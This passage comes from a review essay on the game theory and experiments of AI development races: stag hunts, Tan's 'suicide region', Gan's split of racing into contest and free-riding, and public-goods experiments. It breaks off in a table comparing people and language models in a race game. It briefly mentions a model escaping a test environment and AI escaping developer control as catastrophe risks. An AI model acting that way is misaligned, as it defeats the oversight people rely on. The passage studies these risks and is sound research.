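- the capability gap between them;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes all;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
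- technological uncertainty, which Roussel and colleagues describe as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, although in their formulas it only makes the stronger side less certain to win.

Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no such risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win. If only one pauses, the other wins 82 percent of the time when uncertainty is low.

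Suppose the winner takes all, a safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of 1. Racing against an equal rival that pauses is worth 0.57, more than the 0.5 from a mutual pause. If a catastrophe is a loss of 2, racing alone is worth only 0.45, so a mutual pause is stable. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, so the states are in a stag hunt.

The four strategic worlds are the possible results:

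- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race.
- In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

For two equal states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these boundaries:

| | Cost of catastrophe above which a mutual pause is stable | Cost above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
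|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, low uncertainty** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty** | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, a catastrophe needs to be only about half as bad to make a mutual pause stable. This is because racing improves a state's odds of winning by the same amount as before, but winning makes less difference. More uncertainty has a similar effect because racing improves the odds less. With moderate uncertainty, a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 68 percent of the time instead of 82 percent.

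Subversion, in which the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, requires a clear leader. In the case with low uncertainty and a catastrophe whose harm is set at 2, a lead of 0.2 would let the frontrunner win 88 percent of the time if both states did the same thing. The laggard races because doing so while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The frontrunner pauses anyway because it remains the favourite and its own win would then be safe. The leader therefore slows down, contrary to the usual fear that it can't, but the world is still exposed to a reckless laggard.

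Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. They make this easier to show by assuming that a pause has no downside except a worse chance of winning. In the build-or-not game, where a mutual pause means giving up the prize, a 15 percent risk of catastrophe makes restraint stable only if the catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. They also argue that governments increasingly see the potential harm as high, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but not whether any government puts the harm above the threshold. Roussel and colleagues themselves think that competition still dominates.

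### The suicide region

A worse catastrophe makes a pause easier to sustain in all these models. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it has no such effect once a race is under way. Two states are each able to deploy an AGI. Deploying costs 10, the AGI works with probability 80 percent, and a failure costs each state 500 (the numbers are illustrative). If the prize is V and the winner takes all, the state that deploys first expects

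0.8V − 100 − 10,

where 100 is the expected cost of a catastrophe. The other state gets no share of the prize but still suffers any catastrophe, so it expects −100. The 100 appears in both payoffs and cancels. A state therefore prefers to go first whenever 0.8V is more than 10, which means a prize above 12.5. But going first brings an expected profit only if the prize is above 137.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. For a prize of 100, the first state expects to lose 30 and deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose 100 if its rival went first.

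If a catastrophe cost 1,000 instead of 500, the bottom of the region would stay at 12.5 and the top would rise to 262.5. Tan concludes that a greater danger doesn't deter the race and only makes it more wasteful. For the same reason, Tan expects a limited AI disaster to fail as a warning.

The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if you don't. Tan states this assumption and contrasts it with the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which the countries choose before the race begins. If the rival would also hold back, deploying would bring an expected loss of 30 and waiting a loss of 0, so you would wait. The suicide region is exactly the range of prizes for which the game is a stag hunt. As the danger grows, a mutual pause becomes stable for larger prizes, so Tan's result describes what happens when trust fails and doesn't rule out a pause. A limited disaster might still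 help if it persuaded each side that the other now wanted to stop.

Tan's extension to developers who think they are safer than their rivals is more troubling. Suppose you believe your AGI has an 80 percent chance of working and your rival's has a 70 percent chance. If the rival goes first, you expect to lose 150 from a catastrophe. If you go first, you expect to lose at most 110, so you would do it even if the prize were worth nothing. Here the loss from a catastrophe doesn't cancel out, and a larger loss makes you more eager to go first. Both sides can reason this way, although at most one of them is right. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman.

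One of Tan's remedies is to make a developer put up a large deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Only the developer that deploys would lose the money, so this loss wouldn't cancel. To match the full harm to both sides, the deposit would have to be twice what the catastrophe would cost each of them. Tan admits that nobody could pay that if the catastrophe were global ruin.

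### Racing without a final prize

Tan's confident developer could race without a prize, but only because it feared its rival's carelessness. Fudenberg and Koh show that ordinary commercial motives are enough to cause a race. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from zero to a maximum speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm's AI is no further along than safety research. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

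Until then, firms earn profits continuously. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. No firm ever wins, and one that falls behind keeps earning and can catch up. Each firm can either race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means developing only as fast as safety research advances.

Let safety research advance at half the maximum speed, and let a year of full-speed development raise a firm's own profit by 10 percent and lower its rival's by 6 percent. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 4 percent a year. If both pace, they grow by about 2 percent. Racing together is therefore worth an extra 2 percent a year, and both firms prefer it if the risk of disaster is less than 2 percent a year. (The risk here is the same however far the firms go beyond safety research. Fudenberg and Koh also allow it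 to rise with distance.)

A firm that is slightly ahead, has not yet outrun safety research, and expects its rival to race regardless will keep racing if the risk is below 5 percent a year. If it slowed down to pace, its profit would grow by 5 percent a year less, but there would be no danger as long as it stayed in front. In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

If the firms discount future profits by 12 percent a year, the value of each path to a firm, measured in years of its current profit, is:

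| Annual risk beyond the safety line | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 11.1 | 10 | Racing |
| **3%** | 9.1 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| **6%** | 7.1 | 10 | Pacing |

At 3 percent, the firms are in much the same position as players in a stag hunt. Both would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. Pacing can last because a firm that speeds up gains little if its rival sees this and follows. The threat to follow is credible because racing is an equilibrium.

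If the risk of disaster is 1 percent a year, the firms face no dilemma, because both earn more by racing. An agreement between them would not help, since neither wants one. Yet that risk adds up to a chance of about 10 percent over a decade. The firms accept it because a disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

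Pacing gets harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a fixed delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that cheats can use the delay to build a lead it will never lose. By their formula, firms in the example can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 3.9 years if the annual risk is 3 percent, but only about eight months if the risk is 2.2 percent. Above 5 percent, they can sustain it with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the firms, such as the nonprofit METR, could in effect shorten the delay by reporting on internal models.

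Racing therefore doesn't need a winner-take-all prize. Fudenberg and Koh's firms race because greater capability earns more money every year, much as countries emit because cheap power is useful every year. The upper cutoff of 5 percent doesn't depend on β, so it would be the same if the firms barely affected each other's profits, but the lower cutoff would rise from 2 percent to almost 5. Between 2 and 5 percent, the firms can race whether or not they are close rivals, but only rivalry makes them wish they had both slowed down, which gives them a reason to agree on pacing.

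A final prize makes more difference when the danger is high. Fudenberg and Koh's firms stop racing when the annual risk is above 5 percent, whereas in the build-or-not game, building is the best response to a rival who builds unless catastrophe is certain. A firm that slows down while it leads reduces the risk and can keep competing afterwards, but a player who stops in the build-or-not game loses the prize for good and leaves the risk unchanged. Both features matter, since players competing for the same prize would hold back at risks above about 11 percent if each AI carried its own risk. If AI offered no final prize, developers might well keep racing when the risk was low, but they would have less reason to continue once they agreed that the danger was great.

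## How much of the racing comes from the prize and how much from free-riding

Even if AI developers did not want to beat one another, they could still make AI dangerous by each leaving the others to pay for safety. Suppose one lab spends a year learning how to tell when a model is deceiving its testers, then publishes the method. Every other lab can use it for free. Robert de Neufville of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute sorts collective action problems partly by whether a good is excludable (a supplier can restrict it to particular users) and whether it is rivalrous (using it uses it up). Published safety research is neither, so each lab would rather use what the others find than pay for its own.

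Incident reports have the same drawback. A lab that reports how its model escaped a test environment helps its rivals prevent the same accident, but bears the embarrassment and any legal trouble alone. The European Union's AI Act therefore requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the scope of this duty is uncertain, and calls for stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

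Public trust in one lab also depends partly on how careful the others are. If one lab's carelessness causes a disaster, voters and regulators may turn against the whole industry, so a lab that spends money on caution protects its rivals' reputations as well as its own.

None of this requires a prize, since a lab can free-ride in these ways without caring whether it finishes ahead of the others.

### A commons without a race

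LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) modelled this kind of free-riding in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* to find out when AI researchers would follow ethical guidelines that nobody enforces. At least 84 such documents were in circulation at the time.

The game has a population of 100 researchers, divided into groups such as labs or university departments. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1 and either cooperates by following the guidelines, which uses up some of it, or defects, which uses none. If enough members of a group cooperate, nobody in it is harmed. Otherwise, everyone in the group may lose part of what they started with, including those who cooperated.

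Suppose that cooperating costs 0.1, that failure costs each member 0.5 on average, and that half the group has to cooperate. Your choice changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be one cooperator short. In a group of four, if each of the others is as likely to cooperate as not, the chance of this is 37.5 percent. Cooperating then saves you 0.19 on average, which is more than it costs. In a group of twenty, the chance is only about 18 percent, so cooperating saves you 0.09 on average, which is less than it costs.

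Researchers in the game occasionally compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Cooperation spread most easily when it required little sacrifice, when groups were small, and when researchers thought that failure was likely and would cause large losses. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend short, modest guidelines that small groups adopt voluntarily, rather than one demanding global code.

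The advice about small groups doesn't apply to catastrophes. In the game, a group suffers only from its own failures, so a careful lab is safe whatever happens elsewhere. If one lab's accident could ruin everybody, dividing researchers into small groups would not make any of them safer.

The game also leaves out competition. A defector's only gain is the 0.1 saved, because no researcher profits from getting ahead of a colleague. The game may be a good model of why people skip safety paperwork, but it can't explain why a lab would hurry.

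### Cooperation between companies that compete

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, expect AI companies to bear less of the harm from unsafe products than ordinary manufacturers do. A carmaker that sells cars with faulty brakes loses customers and lawsuits. But customers can't easily judge whether a complex AI system is safe, some harms are too diffuse to blame on one company, and a disaster could cost more than any company could pay.

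Competition makes the problem worse, because a rival can get ahead while a company is testing. Askell and her co-authors compare the result to industrial pollution, another collective action problem between companies that hurts the public. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by reaching the market early, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

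They list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that the other company will cooperate, a high payoff from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from cheating a cooperator, and a bad outcome if both cheat. Suppose two companies get 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if neither is. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 6. A company should then be careful if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to be careful too. If liability law reduces the careless company's 6 to 2, the required trust falls to 33 percent. Compensating the careful company so that it gets 2 instead of 0 has the same effect.

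Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, but their description of it already includes a race. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but concede that it may not, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from the market's response. They also doubt that the race has a finish line, and suggest that companies may keep trying to stay ahead.

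The careless company in the example gets 6 partly because it saved money on testing and partly because it took business from its careful rival. To find out how much each matters, we need a model that separates them.

### Both forces in one model

Gan does this in a model of three equal labs going through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides once what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Labs that use 50 percent for capabilities finish the period in 18 months.

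The danger grows as models become more capable, and it is higher when they improve quickly. Safety knowledge, which builds up over time, reduces it. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. A slower lab therefore reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, although it also spends longer there.

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win the prize but does not guarantee it.

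To compare the incentives, Gan asks how much one more month would reduce the danger, measured by cumulative hazard. This is the sum of each month's risk of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A risk of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which corresponds to an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is how much cumulative hazard falls when all the labs take one month longer, so a V of 1 percent means a fall of 0.01.

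In the main version of the model, V is high when labs move fast and falls as they slow down. Labs slow down until an extra month of delay would do them more harm than good. Gan calls the value of V at this point the hurdle, and the hurdle depends on who decides.

Suppose first that a common rule sets the same pace for every lab. The prize goes to one of them whatever the pace, so the only cost of another month is that they all wait longer for their payoffs. If they discount the future at a rate of r per month, the rule that is best for them jointly slows them down until

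V = r.

Now suppose that each of N labs decides for itself, but a lottery awards the prize without regard to speed. A lab that takes a month longer still loses r by waiting. But it reduces only the hazard from its own work, which is 1/N of the total, so it slows down only until V/N = r, or

V = Nr.

If speed does affect who wins, a lab that delays also loses some of its chance at the prize. Gan writes κ for the strength of this effect. When all N labs start with equal chances, a one-month delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N². With three labs and κ = 0.075, that is 1.67 percentage points. If the prize is worth 3, the delay lowers the lab's expected winnings by 0.05. This is 2.5 percent of the 2 it expected to end up with, which was its business, worth 1, plus a third of the prize.

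In general, this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs could end up with, here one half. The lab therefore slows down only until V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With r at 0.25 percent a month, the hurdle for racing labs is about 8.3 percent. Gan divides it into 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. On these figures, the contest accounts for 94 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule.

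Free-riding matters more than that suggests, because it triples the 7.5. A lab that counted all the hazard it created would need only 2.5 percent to make up for its lower chance at the prize. It needs 7.5 because it counts only a third of the hazard. The racing hurdle is 8 points above the common rule's. Free-riding alone would add 0.5 of those points and the contest for the prize alone would add 2.5, while the other 5 arise only when both are present.

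### Why the answer is both 91 percent and 39 percent

Here is what happens when Gan removes one force or both. (The 37 months comes from applying his formula for arrival dates.)

| | Hurdle | Computing power spent on capabilities | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing labs** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest, no hazard externality** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
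| **Hazard externality, no contest** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, a drop of 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that drop depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. If he removes the contest first, the chance falls to 12 percent, so the contest accounts for 63 points, or about 91 percent of the drop. If he removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, so the contest accounts for 27 points, or about 39 percent. The two shares average 65 percent.

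Neither order of removing the two forces is more correct, because their effects multiply. The contest increases a lab's loss from a one-month delay elevenfold, from 0.25 to 2.75 percent of its stake. The externality then triples the hurdle, because the lab counts only a third of the benefit. Together they make the racing hurdle 33 times as high as the common rule's. Whichever force Gan removes first accounts for most of the improvement, because the remaining one does much less harm by itself.

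Both forces get stronger as labs are added. With two labs, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, the labs put everything they can into capabilities, the takeoff period shrinks to less than 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that firms move faster when there are more of them, although their firms divide a fixed stock of resources, while each lab Gan adds brings its own computing power.

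The common rule in the table is close to a complete halt. The labs do almost no capability research and wait for computing power, which doubles every six months, to make up for it. After 69 months they have nearly 3,000 times as much as they started with. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, its best result would be a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. These results reflect only what is best for the labs, because Gan doesn't count the harm that a catastrophe would do to anyone else.

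If AI is less dangerous, the balance shifts and free-riding matters slightly more than the prize. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a common rule lowers that chance to about 4 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of this improvement if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, an average of 44 percent. Its share is smaller because the contest now multiplies the loss from delay by only 2.3, while the externality still triples the hurdle.

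### Publishing everything

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. All the labs would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

Sharing a frontier would also remove the hazard externality. When the three labs work separately, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the hazard it adds. If they shared a frontier, one lab's extra research would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done the same. That lab would get a third of the benefit and count a third of the hazard, so the two would balance as they do under a common rule, and the hurdle would be r.

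The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, relies on a similar effect. It suggests that the US government could require AI companies to spend, for example, 25 percent of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. A company that used this allowance to improve its models' capabilities would use its own computing power but have to share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. Free-riding, which usually leads companies to do too little safety research, would here discourage them from doing dangerous research.

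Gan points out that in practice companies publish late and keep their best ideas to themselves, which would bring back part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also use whatever they published. His model includes the danger from AI that escapes its developers' control, but not from people who might misuse published methods. His result concerns incentives and isn't by itself a good reason to release everything.

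### What one lab can achieve alone

The employees who signed the July petition wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single lab from slowing down, Axios reported. We can use Gan's model to estimate how much a lab would lose by slowing down anyway.

Suppose that one of the three labs adopts the pace of the common rule while the other two do what is best for themselves. The other two slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the lab instead makes a less drastic cut, reducing its research to 10 percent, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three did the same. This is a slightly larger share of a smaller reduction.

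Under Gan's formulas, the lab that slows to the common rule's pace finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth, because the lab is also more likely to survive.

Each rival's expected payoff, meanwhile, more than doubles. Its chance of surviving rises from 25 to 43 percent, which multiplies its payoff by about 1.7, while its better chance at the prize multiplies it by only about 1.2. The rivals therefore gain more by free-riding on the cautious lab's safety than by taking some of its chance at the prize, much as Juvshik expected of companies that kept working through a pause. One lab's caution helps the others here because each lab's work adds its own risk. In the build-or-not game, only the first AI was dangerous, so stopping alone made nobody safer.

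### How far to trust the split

Nobody has measured how much a month's lead improves a lab's chances, so Gan works backwards from the assumption that labs use 50 percent of their computing power for capabilities, which implies that V is 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality explain 0.75 of this, and he chooses κ so that the contest explains the rest. If labs have some other reason to hurry, this method includes its effect in the contest's share.

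One such reason could be that labs don't believe in the danger. The less dangerous AI is, the less an extra month is worth, and the easier it is to explain why labs don't wait. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the labs in Gan's model spend more than 50 percent on capabilities even without a contest. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These aren't directly comparable, because his figure assumes a full-speed takeoff and should be higher. But labs act on the risk they perceive. If their leaders privately put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, impatience and free-riding alone can explain their haste in the model, even if the true risk is 75 percent.

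Labs may also be more impatient than Gan assumes. His discount rate of 3 percent a year seems low for companies that depend on investors hoping for quick returns. At 11 percent, labs without a contest would still accept a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. Interpolating between his results suggests that the contest would then account for about 69 or 31 percent of the improvement, depending on the order, so the average would fall from 65 to about 50 percent. At 33 percent a year, the contest would account for none of the improvement.

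Labs in Gan's model receive nothing until the end, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn more every year as their AI improves, and can race for that reason alone. If real labs also race for this yearly income, Gan's method attributes some of that ordinary commercial motive to the prize.

We also can't tell from his calculation whether the prize is winner-take-all. Only the product of κ and π affects how hard labs race, so a large prize that depends weakly on speed can produce as much racing as a smaller one that depends on it strongly. In the main version, the prize is half of the labs' total final value, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A prize worth a quarter of the total would fit equally well if the same lead multiplied the odds by 6.

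The model's most important assumption about safety is that time makes AI safer. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down. Gan sets the rate of learning by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Its 40 percent was also for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it, rather than for a 12-month pause.

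If such a pause left the chance above about 49 percent, or if a full-speed takeoff took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make the labs choose the speed Gan assumes. They could still race, though. With a nine-month takeoff and the original κ, they put everything they can into capabilities.

Gan tests many other values, changing one at a time. In these tests, removing the contest first accounts for 69 to 96 percent of the improvement, and the average over both orders falls below half only when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. This suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the exact values. But in nearly all the tests he again chooses κ to produce a speed he has assumed, so they can't show whether something other than the contest causes that speed.

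The labs in Gan's model also can't respond to each other, because each chooses its pace once. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, and this sometimes lets them hold back without any rule. Gan accepts that letting labs respond could change his results. It would probably make the race look less inevitable, at least among labs that can see what the others are doing.

Finally, Gan fixes the amount of safety research, so his labs can free-ride only by going too fast. When he raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of every lab's computing power, the labs use some of the extra safety to go faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule. The White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, could therefore have only a limited effect in his model. But his labs can't cut their own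 safety research in the hope of using another lab's, or keep quiet about an accident that could have warned the others. Including these choices would probably increase the share of the danger that comes from free-riding.

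## How people and AI models behave in laboratory races

In the models so far, players do whatever gives them the highest payoff. In experiments with real money, people tend to hold back more than these models predict when they share a good, and to compete harder than predicted for a prize.

### Shared goods

In a typical public-goods experiment, each of four people gets 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each token contributed earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But people usually contribute about half of their tokens at first and less in later rounds. Many seem willing to contribute as long as others do, and cut back when they see others free-riding.

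In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues changed the game to resemble dangerous climate change. Groups of six received €40 each and had ten rounds to collect €120, with each player paying €0, €2 or €4 a round. If a group fell short, its members had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance, depending on the group, of losing everything they had left. Most groups missed the target, and even when the risk was 90 percent only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

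The failures at low risk were not necessarily due to free-riding. If every player pays a fair share of €20, the group meets the target and each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each expects to keep €36 when the risk is 10 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €4 when it is 90 percent. So 90 percent was the only risk level at which the groups had a clear reason to pay. At that level, a player who expects the others to contribute €100 gains by paying the last €20, but one who expects them to fall well short does better by keeping the money, much as in a stag hunt.

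Groups' success rates vary a lot between experiments. *Resource heterogeneity* repeated the 90 percent version, and every group reached the target. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, 60 percent of groups of six succeeded in their first game, compared with 33 percent of groups of eighteen. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found less success in larger groups, and nearly twice as much success when players could communicate.

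Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

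In some groups the students knew the threshold was 150 chips. If the other nine contribute 135, your 15 chips cost you €6 and save you €15, so you have no reason to free-ride. In other groups the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, one more expensive chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to you, plus the usual €0.05, and €2 to the group as a whole. But the chip costs you €1, so the students were back in a prisoner's dilemma.

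| | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold and loss known** | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **Only the loss uncertain** | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **Only the threshold uncertain** | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Both uncertain** | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups contributed so little that disaster was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80 percent risk. Students in these 20 groups had proposed higher targets than students who knew the threshold, but most then contributed less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

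A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that people still cooperate when the threshold is slightly uncertain, but not when it is very uncertain. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews later experiments, reports that even a very uncertain threshold is better than none.

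Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know that danger begins where their AI outruns safety research, but real developers don't know where it begins. If the people who run AI labs are anything like these students, agreeing on which systems would be too dangerous to build may restrain them more than agreeing that AI could be catastrophic.

### Contests

People who compete for a prize usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) surveys 30 experiments with the raffle-like version of Tullock's contest, where r = 1. Subjects spent significantly too much in 28 of them, and the median excess was 72 percent. With two contestants and a prize of 100, each would spend 43 instead of 25, which cuts each one's expected profit from 25 to 7. In several experiments, subjects lost money on average.

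Overspending increases with the number of rivals. In one experiment in the survey, it was 30 percent with two contestants, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. At 230 percent, nine contestants together spend almost three times the prize's value.

Confusion probably explains some of this overspending. In another experiment the equilibrium was 22.5, and subjects spent an average of 29.3 when they had 60 to spend but 21.0 when they had 40. People who choose more or less at random will overspend if they have a lot to spend. Confusion could also explain some of the generosity in public-goods games, where the selfish choice is zero and any mistake looks like a contribution. But it can't explain all of it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with an uncertain threshold, the most common contribution was exactly ten chips, which is what you would give if you were willing to buy all the cheap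 chips and none of the expensive ones.

Many people also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta asked subjects to compete for a prize worth nothing, more than 40 percent still paid to take part, though some may have thought he expected them to. Other experiments link overspending to spite and to a desire to finish ahead of others, motives that emitters in the standard model lack.

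In laboratory contests, spending is closer to the equilibrium when the prize is divided in proportion to effort than when one contestant takes it all, although the two rules should lead to the same spending if contestants care only about their average winnings. An indivisible prize may therefore make people compete harder than the theory implies, perhaps because they want to beat somebody. However, a share is also easier to understand than a gamble, and subjects learn more from seeing their share each round than from winning or losing a raffle, which could also explain the difference.

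When two rivals can talk to each other, they usually agree to spend almost nothing on competing. In some experiments, pairs often let a coin toss decide who got the prize, even when one side was stronger or the loser of the toss was free to keep competing. These rivals did better than the students who made pledges to each other about an uncertain threshold, although two people can reach an agreement more easily than ten.

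### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a version of Han's theoretical race into an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Pairs of players acted as rival technology companies, and each player chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe move took a player forward 1 step, while an Unsafe move took them forward 1.5 steps and earned slightly more money immediately. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

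The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split them. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. In the 60 percent treatment, for instance, a winner that had made half its moves Unsafe faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

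For players who always make the same move, the average payoffs to you are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Only you Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Only your rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

In the 10 percent treatment there is no dilemma, because both players do slightly better if both are unsafe. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs form a stag hunt. But players can change moves between rounds, and a lead of half a step wins the whole prize, so the temptation to cheat a little is very strong. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in a nine-round race has an expected payoff of 99 even in the 90 percent treatment, because the chance of a setback is then only 10 percent.

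Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between 60 and 90 percent, although they had predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely at 90. Contrary to their expectations, people's attitudes to risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict Unsafe play.

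The difference from the 10 percent treatment is small to moderate (about a third of a standard deviation) and may not be due to the risk at all. The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. After they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

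The rival's previous move mattered more. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled, which would raise a 45 percent chance to about 66 percent. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs a new test.

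The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of playing Unsafe next by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again, possibly because players who like taking risks tend to get ahead.

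### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average.

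This table gives the percentage of Unsafe moves at each level of maximum risk for people and five of the models, along with the prediction of an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread by imitation:

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
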